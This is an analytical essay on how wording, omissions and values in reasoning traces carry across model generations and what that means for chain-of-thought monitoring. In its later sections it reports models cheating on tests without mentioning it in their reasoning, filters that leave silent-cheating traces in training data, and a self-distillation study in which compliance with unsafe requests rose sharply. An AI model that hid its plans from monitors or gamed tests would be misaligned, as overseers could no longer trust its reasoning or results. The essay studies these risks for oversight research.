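Strange passages that a developer leaves in its training data can pass to the next model, and through that model's traces to the one after. Two older lines of research studied similar loops. Generative models trained on their predecessors' output lost rare forms, and invented languages became more regular as they passed from learner to learner. Neither line of research involved reasoning text or a reward for correct answers, but both are a fair guide to what copying does by itself.

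### When rare forms vanish

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens to models trained repeatedly on model-generated text, an effect it calls model collapse. The models first lose the rarest parts of the original data, and later settle on a narrow range of outputs that may look nothing like that data.

The simplest version needs no mistakes in learning. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and writes M samples for its successor. A phrase with a share q of the text is missing from all M samples with probability

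(1 − q)^M,

and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. If nothing favours one phrase over another, the process ends with a single phrase, and each phrase's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share. A phrase that starts at 2% will therefore die out 98 times in 100.

Chance removes wording slowly when the dataset is large, though. If one trace in 10,000 contains a phrase, about 100 traces in a million will contain it, and the phrase will almost certainly survive that round of training. Over a few generations, chance alone should remove only very rare wording.

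Real models also make mistakes, and these can build up. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on continuations written by the one before. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better), and later models were 20 to 28 points worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, the fifth listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. On average, the text became more typical of what the original model would write, but it also included more sequences that the original would never have produced.

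For reasoning text, this predicts more stock phrases and fewer unusual ways of wording a step. That isn't obviously bad for a reader, since very rare, strange words also tend to disappear. The growing number of odd sequences is more worrying, because a person can follow a repetitive argument but not one that turns into an unrelated list.

Later work has made the result look less general. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), analyses such as one by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. Performance also fell only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original human-written text in every round. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, cites work by Bertrand, Gerstgrasser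 and their colleagues (both 2024) in which mixing in real data, or letting it accumulate alongside the generated data, could keep repeated training stable.

Han also cites Ferbach and colleagues (2024), who found that when someone selects which outputs to train on, repeated training starts to optimize for that person's preferences. This is closer to what AI developers do, because they train on selected traces rather than everything a model writes. A developer who selects only for correct answers also gets more of any other features that tend to accompany correct answers.

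Filtering model-written training data doesn't always prevent damage. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes retraining four families of coding models on their own programs for five rounds. It reports that every family ended below its starting score on two coding benchmarks, and that filtering the programs, whether by outside checks or by the model's own review, changed the size of the drop but didn't prevent it.

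The damage may also be hard to see at first. In experiments reported in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), the variety in a model's predictions shrank well before the usual performance measures got worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes outputs that become more templated and less natural, sometimes after only a few rounds of training.

Something similar can happen during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from its own attempts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes reports of AI agents whose plans and explanations became more templated and less specific to the task. A monitor could easily read such reasoning but learn little from it.

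### When languages become more regular

In iterated learning, each learner picks up a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way. Kirby (2017) reviews two decades of this research in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. Many of the simulations began with a language that paired signals and meanings at random. As the language passed from learner to learner, it developed parts that learners could recombine.

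This happens because no learner observes the whole language. Suppose a language has an unrelated name for every coloured shape. A learner who never hears the name for a red square has to make one up, so the original name is lost. If instead "ti" means red and "bo" means square, the learner can work out "tibo" without having heard it. Regular patterns are therefore more likely than exceptions to be passed on to the next learner.

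People behave similarly. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes an experiment in which Kirby and colleagues (2008) taught volunteers random strings for 27 scenes of moving coloured shapes, then taught each person's answers to the next. Each learner saw only half of the language but had to label every scene. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* reports that languages in such experiments become easier to learn and more systematic when people also use them to communicate.

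Tamariz and Kirby tested the effect of the bottleneck by asking people to reproduce an abstract drawing, then giving each result to the next person. The drawings became steadily simpler when people had to work from memory, but later versions were as complex as the first when the drawing stayed in view.

We can describe the learner's contribution with Bayes' rule. A learner who has observed data d judges a possible language h by

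P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h).

P(d | h) is how well the language explains the data, and P(h) is the learner's bias before seeing any data. When the data fit two languages equally well, a learner who always picks the likelier language will pick the regular one, whether the learner's bias towards it is slight or strong. In one model that Kirby describes, the strength of the bias made no difference to how regular the language became, but giving each learner less data made the language more regular.

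For reasoning text, the learner is a new model whose bias comes mostly from pretraining on human writing. Under iterated learning, inherited traces should therefore move towards wording the new model was already likely to produce, which is mostly ordinary English. This is a reason to expect k, the share of earlier drift that a successor inherits, to be below 1.

The pull toward the new model's bias may be weak in practice. A million traces carry a lot of information from one model to the next, and if a habit appears in thousands of them, that bias has little effect on whether the new model learns it. The bias will also change if more of the pretraining text comes from models. And text that is easy for a model to learn may not be easy for a person to read. For example, a model could quickly learn a fixed string like o3's "they parted disclaim marinade" because it is very regular.

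People also had to communicate with each other in the laboratory languages. Kirby explains the languages' structure as a compromise between what is easy to learn and what is useful. A reasoning trace only has to be useful to the model that writes it, so the same compromise could produce a different structure.

### What a reward adds in each generation

Neither theory includes a reward that keeps favouring some wording. To see what one could do, recall that the best model for a single run multiplies the reference model's probability for each trace and answer by exp(R/β), then rescales. Suppose the next model copies the result perfectly, uses it as its own reference, and trains on the same problems. Then, leaving out the rescaling,

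π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(R/β) = π₀ · exp(2R/β)

πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp(nR/β) = π₀ · exp(R / (β/n)).

So n rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by n. Ten rounds with β = 1 can move the model as far as one round with β = 0.1, even though each round keeps the model close to that round's reference. If the developer instead measures every round against the original model, the best model is the same in every generation and the changes don't accumulate.

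However, rewarding only correct answers soon stops changing the wording. In the earlier example, a plain trace started out twice as common as a more successful clipped one, and one run with β = 0.1 reduced that ratio to about 1.33 to 1. After ten such runs the ratio is still 1.33 to 1, because the model now answers correctly after either trace, so both earn the same reward. With β = 1 the ratio falls more slowly, to 1.60 to 1 after one run and 1.34 to 1 after five, but it levels off at the same value.

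Shorthand needs a lasting advantage to keep spreading. Harder problems in each generation could provide one, and so could a length penalty, which favours the shorter trace every time. With the penalty used earlier (0.0005 per token and β = 0.1), a trace that is 81 tokens shorter than an equally successful one has its odds multiplied by about 1.5 each generation.

### An illustration with shorthand

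To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 2% of reasoning steps use some shorthand, and that each generation of training multiplies the odds of using it by 1.5. The starting odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. After five generations they are 0.0204 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.155, so about 13% of steps use the shorthand. After ten they are about 1.18, so about 54% of steps use it.

Now suppose that a fraction f of each round's training data is fresh text, in which the shorthand still makes up 2% of steps. If s is its share in one generation, the share in the next is

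s (next generation) = (1 − f) · 1.5s / (1 + 0.5s) + 0.02f.

The first term is the share after training has multiplied the odds, and the second is what the fresh text contributes.

| Fresh text in each round | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 54% | Nearly all steps |
| 30% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

The results for 30% and 50% fresh text differ so much because a threshold lies between them. While shorthand is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about 1.5 · (1 − f), where f is the fraction of fresh text, apart from the small amount of shorthand in the fresh text itself. This factor is above 1 when f is less than a third, so shorthand spreads until it is common enough for its growth to slow. When f is more than a third, shorthand stays rare. If the odds of shorthand doubled in each generation, the threshold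 would be one half.

The earlier rough estimate added a fixed amount of drift per generation. Here the drift grows in proportion to its current level, so the increase is small at first and easy to miss. A developer who checked the unmixed version after two generations would find the shorthand in about 4% of steps.

Fresh reasoning text is also harder to get than fresh ordinary prose, because few people write down everything they think while solving a problem. A developer could use traces from an early model, but those would reflect that model's habits.

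### What one round of copying passes on

Four recent studies help show how much a new model takes from its training text, though none repeats the training over several model generations. Three examine a single round, and the fourth traces one word through the training stages of existing models.

Puduppully and colleagues tested one round of training on scrambled traces. They randomly reordered the tokens in the first 10% of each trace's sentences. Because they scrambled whole sentences, this affected 21% of the tokens. Small models trained on these traces kept their accuracy on hard problems, although none of the traces they wrote were valid. On problems like those in training, their accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 100% for models trained on clean traces.

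Heavier scrambling did lower accuracy. On problems that needed 15 operations, models trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled got 75% right, compared with 99% for models trained on clean traces and 25% for models that had learned to answer without a trace. When the researchers scrambled everything, accuracy fell to 5%. A successor can therefore pick up some garbled text from its training data with almost no loss of accuracy, but its answers get worse if it picks up too much.

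The models also copied habits unrelated to getting the answer. Some learned from traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including those not needed for the answer. On 15-operation problems, these models included about 2.5 unneeded quantities per trace, while models trained on minimal traces included almost none. For habits like these, k seems to be close to 1.

Even when the model was trained on clean data, 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no error in form or arithmetic, and usually went wrong by using the wrong quantity in a step. If a developer trained the next model on this model's correct solutions to hard problems, nearly a third of the examples would contain faulty reasoning. The researchers didn't train that next model, so we don't know whether the errors would accumulate.

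#### The least readable traces taught best

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) also studied a single round of training. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. The training traces were DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or short correct traces that a program generated.

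People then rated the traces. The paper's methods section describes 100 participants, 25 for each kind of trace, but its introduction gives 125. R1's traces scored worst on every measure of interpretability. Participants gave them 3.46 out of 5 for being able to follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for the program's traces. They also found R1's traces more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31.

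R1's traces were nonetheless the best training data for three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. Training on the program's traces, which people liked most, led to some of the lowest accuracy.

This suggests that a developer who picks traces only by how well the next model performs may end up with less readable ones. It isn't good evidence that strange language helps, because R1's traces were also much longer than the alternatives, which could explain both why people found them tiring and why models learned more from them. A score of 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so participants could follow much of what they read. A better test would compare R1's traces with versions rewritten in plainer words but not shortened.

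#### Where "Wait" came from

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they check a step. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through the histories of open models and finds that it nearly always comes from training text, although many people have attributed it to reinforcement learning.

One study covered 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models which hardly ever used the word "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 models whose base lacked the word began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and the typical model in this group used it about 3.5 times per 1,000 tokens. In Olmo 3, use of the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens during midtraining, when the developers added reasoning traces.

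Reinforcement learning then made the word more or less common, depending on the details of the training. In one Olmo 3 run, its frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. The share of uses followed by a comma fell from 89% to 38%, and sentences that opened with the word shrank from about 12 words to 6. Kou and colleagues compare these changes to how common words erode in human languages. But when they trained the same base model with their own version of the algorithm, without a KL term, the word became slightly less common.

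They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces full of "Wait", after which it used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't use the word once in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41% to 78%. The same thing happened when the researchers allowed much longer responses, so the length limit wasn't the reason.

This is good evidence that models inherit wording, and that k is not a fixed number. The next round of reinforcement learning can multiply an inherited habit or erase it. However, the comparisons between released models are observational, since those models differ in much more than their use of one word. "Wait" is also ordinary English with an obvious use, so a word like "marinade" might be less likely to survive.

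The usefulness of "wait" to a monitor also changed. Kou and colleagues gave the Olmo model partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error. By the end of its reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" after 74% of the errors, up from 47%, and after 25% of correct solutions, up from 20%. The word was still more common after errors, but a monitor that treats every "wait" as the same amount of doubt would misjudge the later model.

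#### Traces that begin in the middle

A model can also learn to leave out part of its reasoning. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models using two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Both received the problem, but only the teacher also received the first part of a finished trace. Training pulled the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the student learned to continue as though it had already written that first part.

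The aim was to save tokens, and it worked. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model on graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-5-Mini scored coherence from 1 to 5, based mainly on whether the opening made sense on its own.

| Part of the trace hidden from the student | Accuracy | Average tokens | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.5% | 5,752 | 5.00 |
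| None | 94.3% | 5,253 | 5.00 |
| First 30% | 97.6% | 4,277 | 2.09 |
| First 50% | 98.5% | 3,766 | 1.42 |
| First 70% | 98.5% | 3,650 | 1.29 |

One trace from the last group opens with "3, 3, 2, 4? Wait, vertex 3 is color 3". The model seems to be checking a solution it never wrote down. The words are ordinary, so this isn't language drift, but a monitor would miss how the model reached that solution.

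The study covers only one round of training. Hiding part of the trace caused the problem, rather than training the model on its own predictions, because the version with nothing hidden stayed fully coherent. A filter for correct answers would keep almost all of the abrupt traces, and a preference for short traces would favour them.

### What happens over several rounds

Two further experiments do repeat the loop, although neither tested whether people or other models could follow the reasoning.

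Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied behaviour instead of wording. They gave a model 20 harmful requests that it initially handled safely. A teacher copy also saw a short harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learned to match the teacher without seeing the cue. The updated student became the next teacher.

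On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for one Qwen model and from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4. A cue telling the model not to help didn't have this effect, and neither did randomly chosen harmless prompts, but the researchers could find particular harmless prompts that did.

Each round in this experiment was a single weight update, so the whole sequence resembles one training run more than many generations of models. Still, the experiment shows that small changes can add up in one direction even when the starting data and the cue both look harmless. If wording can shift in the same way, a developer who checks each trace separately could approve all of them and miss the trend.

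Han's experiment is the closest to a real test of repeated copying. It trained two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, for four rounds on their own answers to school mathematics problems. Such models start with blanks and fill in several at once, rather than writing from left to right. Because they choose the words in each batch independently, they might fill two neighbouring blanks with "Los" and "York", which are each sensible alone but don't fit together.

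The next model learns from these mismatches, so the connections between words weaken in each round. Han estimated the strength of these connections and also tracked where each answer first signalled that it had ended. These are the results for LLaDA when it filled the blanks in random order:

| | Before | After four rounds | After four rounds with half fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of connections between words | 9.99 | 2.55 | 7.30 |
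| Average position of the first end marker | 199 | 47 | 61 |
| Accuracy | 13.5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

When trained without fresh data, Dream changed in much the same way. After four rounds, every answer from both models had text after its end marker.

Fresh data preserved most of the connections between words but did little for the other two measures. Han's theory helps to explain the first result. Suppose that each round multiplies some property of the text by ρ, which is less than 1, and that a fraction λ of the data is fresh. The property then settles at

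λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ρ))

of its original level. If ρ = 0.73 and half the data is fresh, it settles at about 79%. Very small models came close to this prediction. For LLaDA the formula gives only the direction, and it doesn't cover the end markers. A developer who measured one property and found it stable could easily miss another that was still getting worse.

The original LLaDA, not people, wrote the fresh half of the data, filling in one token at a time to avoid mismatches. Han tried only one mixture, in one series of rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much fresh text a developer would need.

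Keeping only correct answers seemed to help at first, as accuracy rose from 13.5% to 21.7%. But the end marker still moved to position 48, and accuracy on the text before it fell to 1.6%. The filter took the last number anywhere in the output as the answer, so it accepted solutions whose answer came after the end marker.

Much of this doesn't apply to ordinary reasoning models, which write one token at a time and so don't produce these mismatches. But the mismatches explain only about half of the first round's shift in LLaDA's end marker. The rest came from learning errors, since the new model ended its answers earlier than its training data did even when it wrote one token at a time. Han couldn't explain why. Ordinary models can make learning errors too, and a small error in the same direction in every generation would accumulate.

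## What the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Claude model families show about inheritance

Han's four rounds are about as far as experiments on repeated copying have gone, and they didn't involve long reasoning traces. AI companies have gone further. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a series of reasoning models and trained some newer models on text that older ones wrote. These series are natural experiments, but it is hard to isolate the effect of this training because the companies changed many things between models, and only DeepSeek has described its steps in much detail.

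### DeepSeek: from R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, without giving it example reasoning traces to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

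DeepSeek suggests that the model mixed these languages because the pretrained model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. That explains the choice of languages, and very little in the training discouraged mixing them. The objective included a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but its coefficient was small (0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training. The penalty therefore limited how far the model could move between replacements, but not how far it could end up from the pretrained model. Changes can accumulate this way within one run, as they can across generations when each model becomes the next one's reference.

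R1-Zero also developed at least one verbal habit during reinforcement learning. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In most of the runs that Kou and colleagues studied, by contrast, models that rarely used the word didn't start using it. Response length may explain the timing, since DeepSeek doubled the maximum at step 8,200 and longer traces leave more room for reconsidering. The habit may also have originated in the pretraining data. DeepSeek didn't deliberately add model-written text, but it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

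#### How DeepSeek made the traces readable

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and first trained it to imitate a few thousand readable traces, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. It sampled several traces from R1-Zero for each problem, kept those with correct answers, and removed any that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results. Marjanović and colleagues note that the exact composition of this dataset is unknown.

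Reinforcement learning came next, with an extra reward for staying in one language:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace).

For an English question, a trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones would earn a language reward of 0.9. Some of the output from this run was still "chaotic and difficult to read", in DeepSeek's words, so the company filtered again, removing traces with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the roughly 600,000 remaining traces and about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1. This round kept the language reward and added a safety reward that scored the reasoning as well as the answer, so more than one reward acted directly on R1's reasoning.

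Guo and colleagues report test scores after each step:

| Model | Latest step | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
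| Dev3 | Fine-tuning a fresh copy on filtered traces and other data | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The cold-start traces seem to have hurt performance at first, since the AIME score fell by 19 points. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the dataset, and later training made up the loss. R1 finished ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, coding and instruction following, but behind it on science and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8 against 88.1. Those two gaps could come from making the reasoning readable or from other differences in the training data, and we can't tell which from the table.

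The second round of filtering seems to have done little harm to performance. Dev3 learned from Dev2's traces after DeepSeek had removed the messy ones, and it scored slightly higher than Dev2 on all four tests in the table. If the mixed-language passages had contained reasoning that the model needed, we would expect Dev3 to score lower. The comparison isn't perfect, because Dev3 also trained on the other 200,000 examples and on additional reasoning problems.

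#### What the language reward cost

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, not on R1. With the reward, the model's language stayed consistent throughout training. The model did about as well at mathematics as it did without the reward, and slightly worse at coding.

The version without the reward was trained on the same cold-start data as R1. Its reasoning was readable at first, but its language became steadily less consistent as reinforcement learning went on. This is evidence against the idea that a good starting point is enough to keep reasoning readable, though it comes from only one small model.

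#### What R1 inherited

R1 learned from R1-Zero's reasoning without becoming as hard to read. In the crude sum used earlier, reinforcement learning still added drift (r was above zero), but filtering and rewriting kept most of it from passing to the next model (k was small). So training on model-written text doesn't have to make reasoning less readable, and in this family it helped restore readability. It's unclear which step mattered most, because DeepSeek used rewriting, filtering and the language reward together.

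R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek wrote its cold-start traces in the first person because it thought users would find them more engaging, and it warns that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should. The style lasted through two rounds of reinforcement learning and a fresh start from the pretrained model. A few thousand examples can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's reasoning style, although DeepSeek also favoured a conversational tone in some of its later data.

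Mixed languages are about the easiest kind of drift to remove, since a simple program can detect Chinese characters in an English trace. That program would miss a word whose meaning had changed, such as "watchers" coming to mean "graders". DeepSeek's human annotators might have noticed such a word in the cold-start data, but they can't have read all 600,000 of the later traces as carefully. The DeepSeek family is good evidence that developers can stop obvious drift from spreading, but much weaker evidence about words with private meanings.

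### OpenAI: from o3 to the GPT-5 series

In OpenAI's models, odd wording seems to have survived from one release to the next. Excerpts METR published from its tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, contain "marinade" and "illusions", both familiar from o3. The repeated words alone don't show how they got there.

Redwood Research reported that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on earlier models' outputs, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly that it trained any GPT-5 model on o3's reasoning. 1a3orn suspects that it did, and guesses that it used o3's traces to save time, either in midtraining or as a warm-up for reinforcement learning.

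#### Copied traces or a shared ancestor

Two unrelated training runs would be very unlikely to both settle on "marinade", so o3 and GPT-5 almost certainly have some cause in common, but it needn't be copied text. They may share a pretrained model, or OpenAI may have trained them on similar problems with similar graders. OpenAI could also have started GPT-5's reinforcement learning from a version of o3's weights, in which case the words would have carried over without appearing in any training data.

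A shared pretrained model is probably not enough to explain why GPT-5 repeats o3's odd words, since Schoen found that those words became common in o3 only during capabilities training. If the two models shared only a pretrained model, GPT-5's own training would have had to amplify the same words again. But in Sullivan and Koller's study of small models, runs that began from the same model seemed to drift in different directions. Copied traces or copied weights would explain the repeated words more simply.

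There is an obvious objection. If OpenAI knew that o3's reasoning was strange, it could have filtered the traces before reusing them. 1a3orn guesses that the company did some light filtering but was wary of doing more. Heavy filtering might also have been impractical. In the alignment test where "Redwood" was most common, it appeared about once every 2,900 tokens. If its uses were spread evenly at random, a 10,000-token trace would avoid the word with probability

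(1 − 1/2,900)^10,000 ≈ 3%.

A filter that discarded every trace containing this word would remove about 97% of them. The word probably appears in clusters, so the actual share would be lower, but o3 also used other odd words. DeepSeek avoided the problem in its cold-start data by rewriting traces as well as discarding them.

OpenAI could settle much of this by searching GPT-5's training data for "marinade", as it searched GPT-5.5's for "goblin". A search limited to reasoning text would show whether that data contained o3's habits. Comparing how often o3 and GPT-5 use the word would then give a rough value for k. METR's excerpts can't provide that value, because the word could appear in a few published passages whether GPT-5 uses it as often as o3 did or a hundred times less often.

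#### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, showed a different oddity. In OpenAI's system card, a report published with the model, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

Simple inheritance can't explain such a jump. If a new model copies a habit from an old one, with k no higher than 1, the habit should stay about as common or become less so. Instead, it became 34 times as common as in GPT-5 and 46 times as common as in the version of GPT-5.2 in the comparison. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as new training data, different reinforcement learning or a weaker penalty on foreign words, unless GPT-5.3-Codex learned from a model that isn't in the comparison. That model could be GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had already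 released, but the card gives no figure for it.

The foreign words did less harm than one might expect from the numbers. Apollo reports that they often made sense as replacements for English words in otherwise English sentences, so a monitor that knows many languages could probably follow them. They were more frequent when the model's reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, so some of them may have been part of a malfunction, though the figures don't show how many.

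#### Reasoning that sounds like an assistant

Schoen reports a change in the other direction, saying that reasoning from newer models in the GPT-5 series reads much more like the polite, helpful prose of a chatbot's answers. Two GPT-5.2 traces published in a study of CoT controllability also lack o3's odd words, although one reader still found their style similar to o3's.

The polish makes Schoen suspect that OpenAI put pressure on the reasoning text. 1a3orn had expected OpenAI to drop o3's habits eventually because the habits brought no benefit, and on that view better training would naturally produce plainer reasoning. OpenAI might also have used cleaner data, either by filtering its traces more heavily or by using traces from models whose reasoning was never as strange as o3's.

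Training pressure on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. Redwood Research thinks this effect and fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs could each have affected monitorability more than the small amount of reasoning that OpenAI's graders saw by accident.

These explanations would leave different evidence in the models' reasoning. If OpenAI only improved its training, odd words should become rarer, but models should be as willing as before to write that they are about to cheat. If OpenAI's training rewarded pleasant reasoning, such admissions should become rarer too. Outsiders can't make this comparison while OpenAI keeps most of its reasoning traces private.

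The OpenAI family gives fairly good evidence that odd wording can persist between releases, but no good evidence that it keeps growing. The odd words from o3 lasted at least until GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and then seem to have faded, while foreign words were rare in two models and then surged in another. A single k and r would be hard to fit to that record.

### Claude: inherited pressure or a good start

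Claude models have mostly had readable reasoning, but people disagree about why. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it used to supervise its models' reasoning directly during reinforcement learning and stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. It still fine-tuned those models on traces from earlier Claude models before reinforcement learning began.

Schoen concludes that the later models' readable style comes from pressure on their ancestors, so they are no evidence of what reasoning looks like by default. nostalgebraist instead takes the same history as support for the view that the starting point largely determines how reinforcement learning turns out, since the later models began with readable traces and stayed readable without direct supervision.

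The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Claude's good starting point was a product of supervision, and both accounts depend on a new model taking much of its style from the traces it copies. They differ on what reinforcement learning does next. If it adds drift by default, the effects of the old supervision should fade. Suppose the first unsupervised generation starts from perfectly readable traces and k is 0.8. Drift would then be r after that generation, 1.8r after the second and 2.44r after the third. If a good start is enough, r is close to zero and readability should stay about the same.

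Claude's reasoning seems to have stayed readable so far, since Schoen describes the reasoning of Fable, a much later Claude model, as readable. That supports nostalgebraist's view only if the pressure on the reasoning stopped, and it may not have. Redwood Research notes that graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three later models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Another researcher, whom Schoen quotes, guesses that spillover from answers has affected every Claude model, and that it matters at least as much as the supervision before Claude 4.5. If so, every reasoning model Anthropic has released was trained with some pressure on its reasoning.

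nostalgebraist replies that pressure doesn't reliably make reasoning more readable. The graders that saw Claude's reasoning had no instructions about what to do with it, whereas OpenAI deliberately trained o3's reasoning text during safety training and ended up with more repetitive loops. Schoen answers that these are different kinds of pressure. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on examples of reasoning, while a grader that prefers helpful, harmless text rewards reasoning that looks acceptable. Schoen is right that o3's loops don't tell us what a grader would do. But his explanation for Claude needs the grader to have had a fairly strong effect, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did.

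DeepSeek ran an experiment that removed the language reward and kept the readable start. The model's language became less consistent, as Schoen would predict. However, the base model was much smaller than Claude, and nobody tested whether its individual words kept their meanings. The most reasonable reading of the two families is that a readable start slows drift, but something else is often needed to stop it. We can't tell from Claude how much else is needed, because Anthropic never trained a comparison model from traces without a supervised ancestor.

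Anthropic could run an easier test on the models it already has. It could take traces from each release since Claude 4.5, remove those from tasks where graders saw the reasoning, and check how well outside readers can follow the rest. If the traces become steadily harder to follow, that would suggest the effect of the old supervision is fading. No change would be harder to interpret, since spillover from answers could also keep the reasoning readable.

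### Habits of omission

A model trained on its predecessor's reasoning traces also learns what to leave out of its own. Suppose an older model writes a million traces for its successor, cheats in 20,000 of them, and admits it in half of those. The developer removes the 10,000 traces where the model admits to cheating. The successor still trains on the other 10,000, which got full marks and never mention the cheating. These numbers are invented, but any filter that relies on admissions in the traces will have this effect to some degree.

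Training pressure on an older model's reasoning could have the same effect without a filter. If training taught an early Claude model not to mention certain plans, its traces would contain few examples of them. A later model might develop similar plans during its own reinforcement learning, but it would have learned to reason by training on traces that rarely mention them. This is part of Schoen's worry about Fable, which rarely mentioned its cheating in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Fable may have inherited this habit from older models' traces, but it may also have developed it in its own training.

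OpenAI's recent models provide limited evidence on whether omissions persist. In one test, a patient suggests a diagnosis, and a monitor has to judge from the model's reasoning whether the suggestion affected its answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model treated the suggestion warily, sometimes considering whether it was a trap, and didn't cite it as evidence. But the suggestion still made the model more likely to give that diagnosis. OpenAI examined the cases the monitor had missed and attributed them to less faithful reasoning.

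The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly dropped this habit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), this model, the largest in its family, more often connected the patient's suggestion to its own conclusion. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test in which a user suggests an answer to a moral question. GPT-5.5 often wrote that the suggestion had influenced it, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often argued about the question itself without mentioning the user. Part of the difference came from GPT-5.6 Sol's shorter traces on this test, and the gap narrowed a lot when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

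Averaged over all the tests, the two models were about equally easy to monitor. If GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on GPT-5.5's traces, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, it didn't simply inherit the older model's omissions, since one became rarer and another more common. One pair of models can't show a trend, but it is some evidence that later training can change what a model omits fairly quickly, even when nobody intends it to.

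Even readable traces might make a new model harder to monitor. One reader of Redwood Research's review suggested that fine-tuning on reasoning, even from a model that was easy to monitor, could teach a model that its reasoning ought to look nice. The model might then leave out a bad plan that it would otherwise have written about openly. The same reader pointed out that training without traces isn't obviously better, because a new model would probably start from the style of ordinary chatbot answers, which developers have trained to look good for years. A developer can start from neither, as DeepSeek did with its pretrained model, but the reasoning that model learned to write was the least readable in its family.

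### Values and attitudes

Traces might also pass on a model's values. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought on how present AI behaviour could shape future models, uses the term "direct inertia" for cases where a current model passes its behaviour to a later one without anybody choosing it.

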